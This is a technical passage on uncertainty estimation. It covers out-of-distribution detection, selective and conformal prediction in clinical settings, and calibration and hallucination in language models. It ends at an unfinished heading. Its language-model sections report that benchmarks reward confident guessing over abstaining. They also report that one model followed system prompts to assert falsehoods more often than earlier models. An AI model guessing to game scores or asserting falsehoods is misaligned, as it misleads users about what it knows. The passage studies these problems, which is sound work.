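Capturing extreme activations (CEA) also checks for a known kind of shift. It implicitly assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce activations above its cutoff much more often than familiar ones do. This assumption is good when a ReLU network receives a value with a misplaced decimal point, which is why CEA could do so well on altered patient records without any examples of unfamiliar data.

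CEA can't distinguish in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs when their features are the same. If a detector uses only the penultimate activations and the logits, its original score and the CEA term both depend only on those activations. An image of a dog and an image of a cat that produce the same activations therefore get the same combined score, whatever the cutoff and weight. If the activations have the same distribution for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, the AUROC must be 50%.

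CEA also adds little when the overlap is partial, because a dog image whose activations all lie below the cutoff keeps its original score. This is consistent with CEA's tiny gains for the CIFAR ResNets on images from other datasets.

Earlier layers could help if they still contain a difference that the penultimate layer has lost, but only if that difference produces unusually large activations. A patient with an unfamiliar disease but unremarkable readings may produce no such activations in any layer. To detect the disease, a hospital would need a measurement that reveals it or a doctor who recognises it.

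## Acting on uncertainty: abstention, prediction sets and clinical use

No uncertainty score catches every wrong or unfamiliar case, so a deployed system needs a rule for acting on an imperfect score. It can decline doubtful cases (selective prediction) or return a set of possible answers instead of one (conformal prediction). Both approaches can offer guarantees on familiar data, but those guarantees can fail when the data change.

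### Selective prediction

A selective classifier combines an ordinary classifier with a rule for when to abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe its performance with two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases it accepts, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. If every error counts as 1, they are

coverage = accepted cases / all cases

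selective risk = errors among accepted cases / accepted cases

Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage, and the risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at each level of coverage. The table shows this for ten cases, in order of decreasing confidence. Each row gives the result of accepting that case and all those above it. The last column gives the risk if the model had ranked all its correct answers above all its errors.

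| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | no | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.90 | yes | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | yes | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.80 | yes | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.70 | no | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.65 | yes | 90% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.55 | no | 100% | 30% | 30% |

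Most of the damage comes from the error at 0.92. To avoid it, the system would also have to decline six of the lower-scoring cases, four of which it gets right.

The model is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.83 and an accuracy of 0.70, but correcting this would not improve the choice of which cases to answer. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes the order of the cases by confidence, so the risk–coverage curve would stay the same. Giving every case a confidence of 0.70 would calibrate the model perfectly on these ten cases, but the system would then have to choose at random which ones to answer, with an expected risk of 30% at any coverage.

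Selective prediction therefore needs good ranking more than good calibration. An operator can set the threshold from the errors observed on labelled cases, even if the confidences are not accurate probabilities. Calibration matters when the operator compares the confidence with a fixed number, as in the cost-based rule for referral.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study the gap between a model's actual accuracy-coverage curve and the perfect one. For a model with accuracy a, perfect ranking gives a selective accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. They trace the gap to five sources: ambiguous labels, a model too simple for the task, poor ranking, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, while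 ensembles and scores based on the network's features narrowed the gap more.

Some of the gap can't be closed. If every patient's outcome is equally uncertain, so that each prediction has a 70% chance of being right, no ranking can bring the expected risk below 30%. A hospital that finds a large gap should check how ambiguous its cases are before blaming the uncertainty score.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

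*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the threshold. The operator can set a maximum risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. In the ten-case example, a maximum risk of 15% gives a coverage of 70%. With a minimum coverage of 80%, the operator would accept nine cases rather than eight, because the risk is slightly lower with nine.

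Ten cases are far too few for such a choice in practice. A threshold that looks safe on a small sample may have been lucky, so Geifman and El-Yaniv use an upper limit on the true risk instead of the observed risk. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort a set of labelled cases, which played no part in training, by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle, and count the accepted cases m and the errors k among them.
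3. Compute the upper limit b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, until it can't be narrowed further.

The limit b is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^{m−j} = δ

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If there are no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. With 300 accepted cases and δ = 0.05, b is about 1%. In other words, a model with a true error rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. The algorithm divides δ among the thresholds it tries, which makes each limit a little stricter.

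Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network that made errors on about 6.5% of all images. They used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold, another 5,000 to test it, and a δ of 0.001:

| Target risk | Risk on test images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

The system thus had to decline roughly one image in five to cut its error rate to about a seventh of the original. The error rate at a given coverage can depend strongly on the score used to rank the images. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, plain softmax confidence gave an error rate of 10%, while the variance across dropout predictions gave more than 20%. The guarantee holds for either score, but with a worse ranking the system can safely accept fewer cases.

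The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If a hospital starts admitting patients on whom the network is confidently wrong, its predictions for them pass the threshold, and the true risk can exceed the limit by any amount.

### Split conformal prediction

A conformal predictor returns a set of classes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model. It needs n labelled calibration cases that the developer did not use for training, and a permitted miss rate α:

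1. For each calibration case, compute a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the true class fits the model's prediction. A common choice is S(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x), one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take as the threshold q the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, return every class y with S(x, y) ≤ q.

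Suppose a model chooses between pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung, and a hospital has nine calibration patients. The probabilities that the model gave to their true diagnoses were 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.75, 0.62, 0.40 and 0.15. The scores are therefore 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.25, 0.38, 0.60 and 0.85. With α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.60, and the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.40:

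| New patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Clot | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | pneumonia |
| B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | pneumonia, heart failure |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | empty |

Patient C's set is empty because no diagnosis fits as well as the true one did for most calibration patients. An empty set always counts as a miss.

The guarantee is

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

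This result follows from counting ranks if the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new patient's score for the true diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. The set contains the true diagnosis if that rank is eight or lower, which has a probability of 8/10. This probability does not depend on the model's accuracy or calibration, but a poor model produces higher scores and larger sets.

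A small calibration set limits the level of coverage a hospital can usefully require. With nine calibration cases and α = 0.05, the threshold's position among the ranked scores would be 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the prediction set must include every diagnosis. A hospital needs at least 19 calibration cases before a prediction set with a 95% guarantee can exclude any diagnosis.

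### What the guarantee averages over

"Coverage" can mean either the share of prediction sets that contain the true class or the share of cases a selective classifier accepts. Calling the first "label coverage" avoids confusing the two.

The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. If a hospital calibrates on one set of nine patients, the label coverage on its future patients will often be well above or below 80%. Assuming no tied scores, the standard deviation of coverage across possible calibration sets is about 12 percentage points with nine patients and about 1.3 points with 999.

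Coverage averaged over patients can hide a complete failure on one group. The model in the earlier example gives every eICU patient a 0.93 probability of survival. If the calibration set is large, the conformal set at α = 0.1 will almost always be "survives" for every patient. Label coverage is about 93%, which satisfies the guarantee, yet the set is wrong for every patient who dies. Calibrating separately on patients who survived and patients who died would prevent this, but with a model this uninformative, every set would then contain both outcomes.

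When a system uses set size to decide when to act, the coverage guarantee does not apply to the single-answer sets alone. Suppose a two-class model produces sets that contain the true class for 90 of 100 patients, and 20 of the sets contain both classes. Those 20 always include the true class, so all ten misses fall among the other 80 patients. If the system acts on these 80 and refers the rest, its error rate is 12.5%, not 10%. An operator who needs to limit the error rate of automatic decisions should use the selective method of Geifman and El-Yaniv, which controls that rate directly.

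### When deployment data differ from calibration data

Exchangeability fails when the new patients differ systematically from the calibration patients. With q at 0.60, as in the diagnosis example, label coverage at another hospital falls to 65% if the true diagnosis scores above 0.60 for 35% of its patients. The target is still 80%. Label coverage is zero for patients whose disease is not among the three diagnoses.

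For example, in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) estimated the errors of networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms, and used conformal prediction to rescale the estimates. They measured miscalibration as the area between stated and observed coverage, which can be at most 0.5. It was between 0.005 and 0.105 on familiar materials, but some methods averaged more than 0.35 on seven unfamiliar datasets of molecules attached to surfaces.

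The ranking was more reliable than the calibration, but not in every case. The rank correlation between estimated and actual error was 0.76 in the best case but negative in others, meaning the model tended to be more certain where it was more wrong. For one method, a richer network and more varied training data reduced the number of datasets with negative correlations from four to one. A chemist could therefore often use these estimates to decide which predictions to check, even where the stated margins of error were far too narrow or too wide.

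#### Weighting the calibration cases

One repair gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new population. The weight of a case is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

the ratio of how common such an input is in the new population to how common it was in the old one. The threshold is then a weighted quantile of the scores.

In the example, suppose that patients like the three with the highest scores are three times as common at the new hospital, while the relative frequency of the others is unchanged. Those three get a weight of 3 and the other six a weight of 1. The new patient also gets a weight of 1 if they resemble the easier cases, so the total is 16. The threshold must cover 80% of this, or 12.8. The eight lowest scores have a total weight of only 12, so q rises from 0.60 to 0.85, and a diagnosis now needs a probability of only 0.15 to enter the set.

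This weighting restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Both conditions are hard to meet. Estimating the weights requires unlabelled data from the new population, and the estimates become unstable when a few cases carry most of the weight. In the example, the nine weighted patients provide about as much information as 6.8 unweighted ones. If the new population includes patients unlike any in the calibration set, no weighting can represent them.

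#### Adapting as outcomes arrive

Adaptive methods adjust the permitted miss rate after each outcome. In a simple version,

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the last set left out the true class and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes balance when one set in ten is a miss, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if the data keep changing.

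This works only if the system learns the true answer. A model that predicts death within 30 days may have to wait a month for each outcome, and in the meantime hundreds of patients may receive prediction sets that are too small. The miss rate is also an average over time, so a month with too many misses followed by one with too few can still average 10%.

#### Calibrating without labels from the new conditions

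Doula (2026), in *Conformal Calibration Transfer*, considers a harder case, in which a hospital or satellite operator replaces a sensor and has labelled calibration data only from the old one. The operator also has unlabelled pairs of recordings in which both sensors captured the same scene.

Doula proves that label-free methods cannot be both always valid and useful. With K classes, any method that guarantees label coverage of 1 − α for every possible relation between inputs and labels must, in the worst case, return sets that average at least (1 − α)K classes. For ten classes and α = 0.1, that average is at least nine.

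To see why, suppose the new labels were completely random and so unrelated to the inputs. A method without access to them would receive the same data as before and return the same sets. A set of three classes out of ten would contain a random label only 30% of the time, so a 90% coverage guarantee would require sets of about nine. Labels from the new conditions would show whether this had happened. Without them, a method has to rely on an assumption about how the old and new conditions are related.

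Doula's own method relies on the paired recordings. It trains a network to translate old recordings into the new format, keeps their labels, and calibrates on the translated versions. The translation is imperfect, so the method also checks for remaining differences:

1. Compute the model's uncertainty, one minus its confidence, on translated recordings and on real ones from the new sensor.
2. At each level of uncertainty, compare the share of translated recordings below it with the share of real ones below it, and take the largest excess.
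3. Add an allowance for sampling error. Call the total δ⁺.
4. Calibrate with a stricter miss rate, α* = max(0, α − δ⁺).

If 70% of translated recordings but only 66% of real ones have an uncertainty below 0.3, and this is the largest difference, the excess is 0.04. With 10,000 recordings of each and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 0.03. Subtracting the total of 0.07 from a permitted miss rate of 10% leaves 3%. With only 1,000 of each, the allowance alone is 0.094, which is almost the whole 10%. The method therefore needs a lot of unlabelled data to give small sets.

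In tests on corrupted photographs and on a change from radar to colour satellite images, this correction reliably maintained label coverage when the translation left larger differences. An alternative that weights the translated recordings was competitive when the weights were stable. Operators can compute Doula's measurements before deployment to choose between the two methods.

The correction assumes that any increase in the true scores also appears as an increase in the model's uncertainty, up to a small error. Overconfidence on out-of-distribution data violates this assumption. If the model is confidently wrong on recordings from the new sensor, its uncertainty stays low, the comparison shows little difference, and the prediction sets stay too small. A few hundred labelled recordings from the new sensor, if available, would be a safer basis for calibration.

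### What happened with real patient groups

Ulmer and colleagues used medical records to test whether models are more uncertain, as they should be, about patients from groups missing from their training data. They worked with doctors to choose groups that a hospital might encounter for the first time, defined by age, sex, ethnicity, type of admission or diagnosis. They then left one group at a time out of the training data and trained models to predict death in intensive care. The methods included ordinary neural networks, temperature scaling, dropout, a Bayesian neural network and three kinds of ensemble, along with two models of the inputs alone.

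In the Boston database, none of them picked out any group except newborns, who differed from the other patients in more variables than any other group did. Many of the missing groups had clearly different averages on individual variables but were scattered among the remaining patients when all variables were considered together.

Failing to recognise an unfamiliar group does harm only when the predictions for it are poor, as they were for emergency admissions. The models were barely better than guessing at recognising these patients as unfamiliar, and their AUROC for predicting death was 71 to 74, compared with about 84 to 85 for most models on the database as a whole. A hospital that trained its model on planned admissions and used it on emergencies would have received worse predictions without a warning. Ulmer and colleagues point out that staff might notice the decline only after several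 patients had been treated.

*Unmasking the Chameleons* shows that a single detector can perform much better on obvious changes than on subtle ones. A normalising flow, which estimates how common each record is, separated eICU patients from MIMIC-IV patients perfectly, with an AUROC of 100.0. The same method reached only 61.1 when the unfamiliar patients differed in ethnicity, the best result of any detector in that test. On MIMIC-IV it scored 31.8 at recognising patients from outside the heart-surgery unit, far worse than guessing. A detector's success on an obvious change is therefore poor evidence that it will catch a subtle one.

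### Are predictions worse for unfamiliar patients?

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) studied the link between unfamiliarity and error directly in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They used records of 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter, about 3.3% of whom died within 30 days. They trained a logistic regression on four hospitals to predict these deaths and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each hospital had been the test set.

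To measure how unfamiliar a patient was, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then tries to reconstruct it. It is less accurate on records unlike its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar patient. They called patients dissimilar if this error was above the 90th percentile. Hospitals can share the trained autoencoder without sharing patient records, which makes the method practical across institutions.

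The Brier score was much worse for dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. At Hospital 4, it rose gradually with dissimilarity, then sharply in the most dissimilar tenth. An overall test had suggested that the model transferred poorly there, but most of the shortfall disappeared when the researchers weighted the hospital's patients to resemble those in the training data. They concluded that the model was still usable at the hospitals that had supplied the training data, as long as a detector withheld predictions for very dissimilar patients.

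What to do at a new hospital depended on how many patients were dissimilar:

- At Hospitals 2 and 3 there were few, so the researchers consider it reasonable to use the model unchanged and flag those patients.
- At Hospitals 1, 4 and 5 they made up a substantial share. Withholding so many predictions would deprive a large group of the model's help, so the researchers recommend adapting the model to them.

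Results at Hospital 5 remained worse even after weighting, which suggests a weakness that unfamiliar patients do not explain. Flagging dissimilar patients would not fix this, since the predictions for familiar-looking patients are also in doubt.

One weakness of comparing Brier scores is that the score also rises when deaths are more common. For a model that gives everyone the correct average risk, the score nearly triples when mortality rises from 3.3% to 10%. If dissimilar patients were also sicker, part of the difference would reflect harder cases rather than a worse model. The larger errors still matter to someone deciding which predictions to check, but unfamiliarity may not have caused them.

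The study forms part of a doctoral thesis awarded in July 2026. Azizmalayeri (2026) reports in *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* that predictions also became less accurate for OOD patients in two other applications, comparing intensive-care units and predicting falls. A wrong estimate of fall risk could affect which patients receive help to prevent a fall.

Errors in the first application can affect a whole hospital. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model*, a study that compares intensive-care units across registries, uses the standardised mortality ratio:

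ratio = observed deaths / deaths expected from the model's predictions

A ratio of observed to expected deaths above 1 indicates a possible problem with the quality of care. Suppose a unit treats 1,000 patients and the model gives each a 10% risk of death, for 100 expected deaths. The estimate is right for 900 of them, and 90 die. The other 100 have a disease that was poorly represented in the training data, with a true risk of 30% under good care, and 30 die. The ratio is 120 / 100 = 1.2, so the unit appears to have 20% too many deaths even though its care is good. Flagging those 100 patients and excluding them would bring the ratio back to 90 / 90 = 1.

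### Workload and thresholds that drift

A flag only helps if someone has time to review it. Suppose a hospital makes 200 predictions a day, 2% of its patients are OOD, and a detector flags half of the OOD patients and 5% of the familiar ones. It raises about ten false alarms and two correct flags a day. If each review takes ten minutes, staff spend about two hours a day on flags. Reviewing a false alarm can still be useful, because the model is sometimes wrong about familiar patients too, but staff who see so many false alarms may stop taking flags seriously.

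The number of flags also changes over time. Suppose novelty scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold initially flags the top 5% of patients. If a change in the patient mix raises the average score by 0.5, the detector flags 12.6% of patients. If the average rises by 1, it flags 25.9%, which is about five times the original workload at the same threshold.

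Resetting the threshold to flag the top 5% of recent patients would restore the old workload, but the detector would then stop flagging some kinds of patients it previously flagged as unfamiliar. This is reasonable only if the model has since been trained on similar patients. Otherwise, patients can gradually become very different from those in the training data without the detector raising more alarms than usual.

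*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) updated the model and the uncertainty threshold together. The study kept training a network on Mexican COVID-19 records as each quarter's data arrived. For each training period, it measured epistemic uncertainty with dropout and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. Predictions below the threshold were consistently more accurate, and their accuracy hardly declined over time. The cases flagged for exceeding it contained most of the errors.

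This result is more encouraging for dropout than that of Ulmer and colleagues, but they tested whether uncertainty could identify where a patient came from, whereas the COVID-19 study tested whether it could identify wrong predictions. The value of catching most errors depends on how many patients the system must flag. A rule that flagged 60% of patients at random would also catch about 60% of the errors.

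A hospital can watch for such changes by recording the share of patients flagged each week and regularly checking a random sample of unflagged predictions against outcomes. The sample is important because a confidently wrong model raises few flags, and checking only flagged patients would not reveal the cases that the detector missed.

### Who takes over

Selective risk covers only the cases that the system keeps. The error rate for all patients is

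coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate of whoever takes over

In the ten-case example, with a threshold of 0.80, the system decides seven cases and gets one wrong. It refers the other three to a doctor, including two it would have got wrong. Referral therefore reduces total errors only if the doctor gets fewer than two of the three wrong. A doctor's average error rate is a poor estimate of their error rate on the referred cases, which are likely to be harder than average.

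How much a doctor can add depends on why the case was referred. If the case is ambiguous, a doctor who sees only the same readings as the model can't remove the doubt, though one who examines the patient might. If the case is novel, such as a disease unfamiliar to the model, a doctor who recognises it has a large advantage. With a flag that distinguishes ambiguity from novelty, the doctor would know whether to look for more information or disregard the model.

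The person also has to be available in time. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to its driver, who may be asleep. An intensive-care unit may have a similar problem at night if its only doctor is busy with another patient. The system then needs a safe default, such as keeping the patient under close observation until someone can decide. A blank display would be a bad default because staff could mistake a missing warning for a low risk.

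Much of this remains untested in practice. The studies of valve patients, COVID-19 records and missing patient groups compared predictions with outcomes already recorded, so they don't show whether a flag leads a doctor to a better decision. A flag might prompt a useful second look, or its absence might make staff trust a wrong prediction more. Azizmalayeri and colleagues call for prospective studies, which would follow the system in use. Such a study would have to count the errors doctors make on referred patients as well as those the model makes on the rest.

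## Confidence and abstention in language models

A language model is a classifier that runs many times. At each step it takes the text so far, gives a softmax probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and adds one of them to the text. Logits, temperature and calibration have their usual meanings at each step. But a user wants to know whether the whole answer is right, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. For the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.3 and a full sentence with the same answer 0.15. The total probability for Paris is then 0.95, although no single wording gets more than 0.5.

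Unfamiliar inputs are also harder to identify. Researchers can name the hospital that supplied a death-prediction model's training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model released with two levels of safeguards, describes the training data only as a proprietary mix of web text, public and private datasets, and text from other models. The form of a question also helps little, because a question about someone's birthday looks ordinary whether the training text contains the date thousands of times or never. The methods below therefore mostly estimate whether an answer is wrong, rather than whether the question is unfamiliar.

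### Confidence signals for text

The confidence signal that takes the least compute is the probability of the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a ten-token answer gets only about 0.35 even if every token has a probability of 0.9. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities corrects for length, but it still treats each wording as a separate answer.

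A user can also ask the model to state a probability. This works with any model, but the number is itself generated text, and training on text alone does not directly tie it to how often the model is right. Instructions can also distort what a model states. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 followed system prompts to assert seemingly low-harm falsehoods more often than recent Claude models did. A variant of asking for a probability is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token "true". The whole response is then a single token, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that next-token calibration is meaningful in such cases.

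Other signals come from asking the same question several times with random sampling. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in 2024, groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. Both need many answers per question and a way to decide which answers mean the same thing.

A probe needs only one pass. It is a small classifier, often linear, that takes the activations h at some layer and estimates the chance that the answer is right:

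p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model's activations carry information about factual accuracy. To use this information, the developer has to learn the weights w and bias b from answers already marked right or wrong, and weights learned on trivia may not work on legal questions.

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times:

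| Wording | Samples | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Canberra, not Sydney" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

The groups have six, three and one members, so agreement is 0.6. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

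Without grouping, the entropy over the seven wordings is 2.72 bits. It would still be 2.72 bits if all seven wordings meant Canberra, but the semantic entropy would then be 0. Grouping can also go wrong, since a program that looks only for city names might file "Canberra, not Sydney" under Sydney.

Ten samples give a rough estimate. If the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.6, the standard error is 0.15, and an answer with a probability of 5% is absent from all ten samples about 60% of the time. More samples would reduce this sampling error, but they can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that always answers "Sydney" has an agreement of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0, just as an ensemble shows no disagreement when all its members make the same error.

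### What post-training does to calibration

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base language model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that post-training affects calibration. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

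Nakkiran and colleagues tested how well calibrated language models are when they answer in free text. They gave trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of maths problems to base and post-trained models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after written reasoning. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the confidence. In over 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered without written reasoning were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of these were overconfident.

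Among three related 7-billion-parameter models, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. This suggests that the training objective affects calibration, since pretraining and fine-tuning on examples both minimise log loss, a proper scoring rule, but preference optimisation does not.

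Nakkiran and colleagues begin their proposed explanation with a miscalibrated model. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of its top answer would reduce the log loss. They prove that a model's confidence over meanings is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that pretraining makes any such loss-reducing adjustment that is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before producing the first token.

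Written reasoning breaks that condition, because the final answer depends on steps the model has not yet produced. On grade-school maths, base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 samples reach the same answer and the other 20 are spread across different answers, the confidence is 0.6, even if such answers are nearly always right. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on the competition problems, so a correction fitted to either set would worsen calibration on the other.

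The researchers also trained a small add-on to predict a base model's spread of answers from the question alone. Models whose spread of answers it predicted well were better calibrated. A developer could run this test before collecting labels because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the evidence comes from one family of models and one set of maths problems.

Temperature scaling is one possible fix, but Mattei and Loureiro point out that a higher temperature doesn't always make a language model more uncertain overall. Suppose a model starts its answer with token A 80% of the time and token B 20% of the time. Token A is followed by one of 1,000 equally likely continuations, while token B is always followed by the same one. The entropy over complete answers is 8.7 bits. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers the chance of A to 67%, which reduces the entropy to 7.6 bits.

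### Why calibrated models still make things up

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well must sometimes hallucinate. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

They relate producing statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random false ones. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

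rate of false output ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the statements above the cutoff. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. The factor of 2 arises because each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, while the model produces each false statement above the cutoff with probability greater than 1/|E|.

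Birthdays are hard for language models because they follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be wrong on at least 20% of them. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound is looser for small datasets, since one of its correction terms is about 12 percentage points with a million training examples.

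Calibrated confidence can still be useful despite this result. A base model with no information about a birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Almost any date it produces would be wrong, but its confidence in each would be only 1/365, which is correct. Ten samples would usually give ten different dates, so a system that checked whether the samples agreed could decline to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. A model that abstains may no longer be calibrated in the sense of δ, because it puts more probability on "I don't know" than the training text does.

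### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests give a developer little reason to make a model abstain. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models are certain to answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 40. Model A abstains on those 40 and scores 60. Model B guesses and can expect 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so it ranks higher.

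Kalai and colleagues (2025) checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and models, and the researchers argue that this is partly why hallucinations persist after post-training.

The remedy is to subtract a penalty L for each wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

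p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). This is Chow's rule with a referral cost of 1 and an error cost of 1 + L. The two models would score as follows:

| Penalty | Answer only if p is above | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 60 | −200 |

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. To test the effect on incentives, they gave four leading models of late 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers are consistent, and abstains if they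 are not.

Without a stated penalty, the results were as follows, in per cent. Each share of wrong answers is the published score with a penalty of 0 minus the published score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right / wrong, no safeguard | Right / wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 |

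The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers told the models that errors carried a penalty, the safeguard improved all four models' scores. It also helped slightly when they told the models that errors carried no penalty, but in that case they used a different version, which chose the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

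Stating the penalty in the prompt changed the models' behaviour even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models were still so overconfident that they scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to be careful only when the prompt contains exam instructions. Scoring answers as right, wrong or abstained also ignores hedged answers such as "probably 1912". The appropriate penalty depends on the use, because a wrong acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift.

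The claim that scoring rules cause guessing is also less certain than the arithmetic. The experiment shows which safeguard a scoring rule would favour, but it doesn't measure how much existing rules caused today's guessing. Preference training can damage calibration by itself, as the three related models suggest. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early models, even though accuracy remained a dominant measure, so developers evidently respond to other pressures too. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reducing hallucinations was a core training objective for that model. Changing the benchmarks would still remove a disincentive to abstain.

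### Training for calibrated confidence

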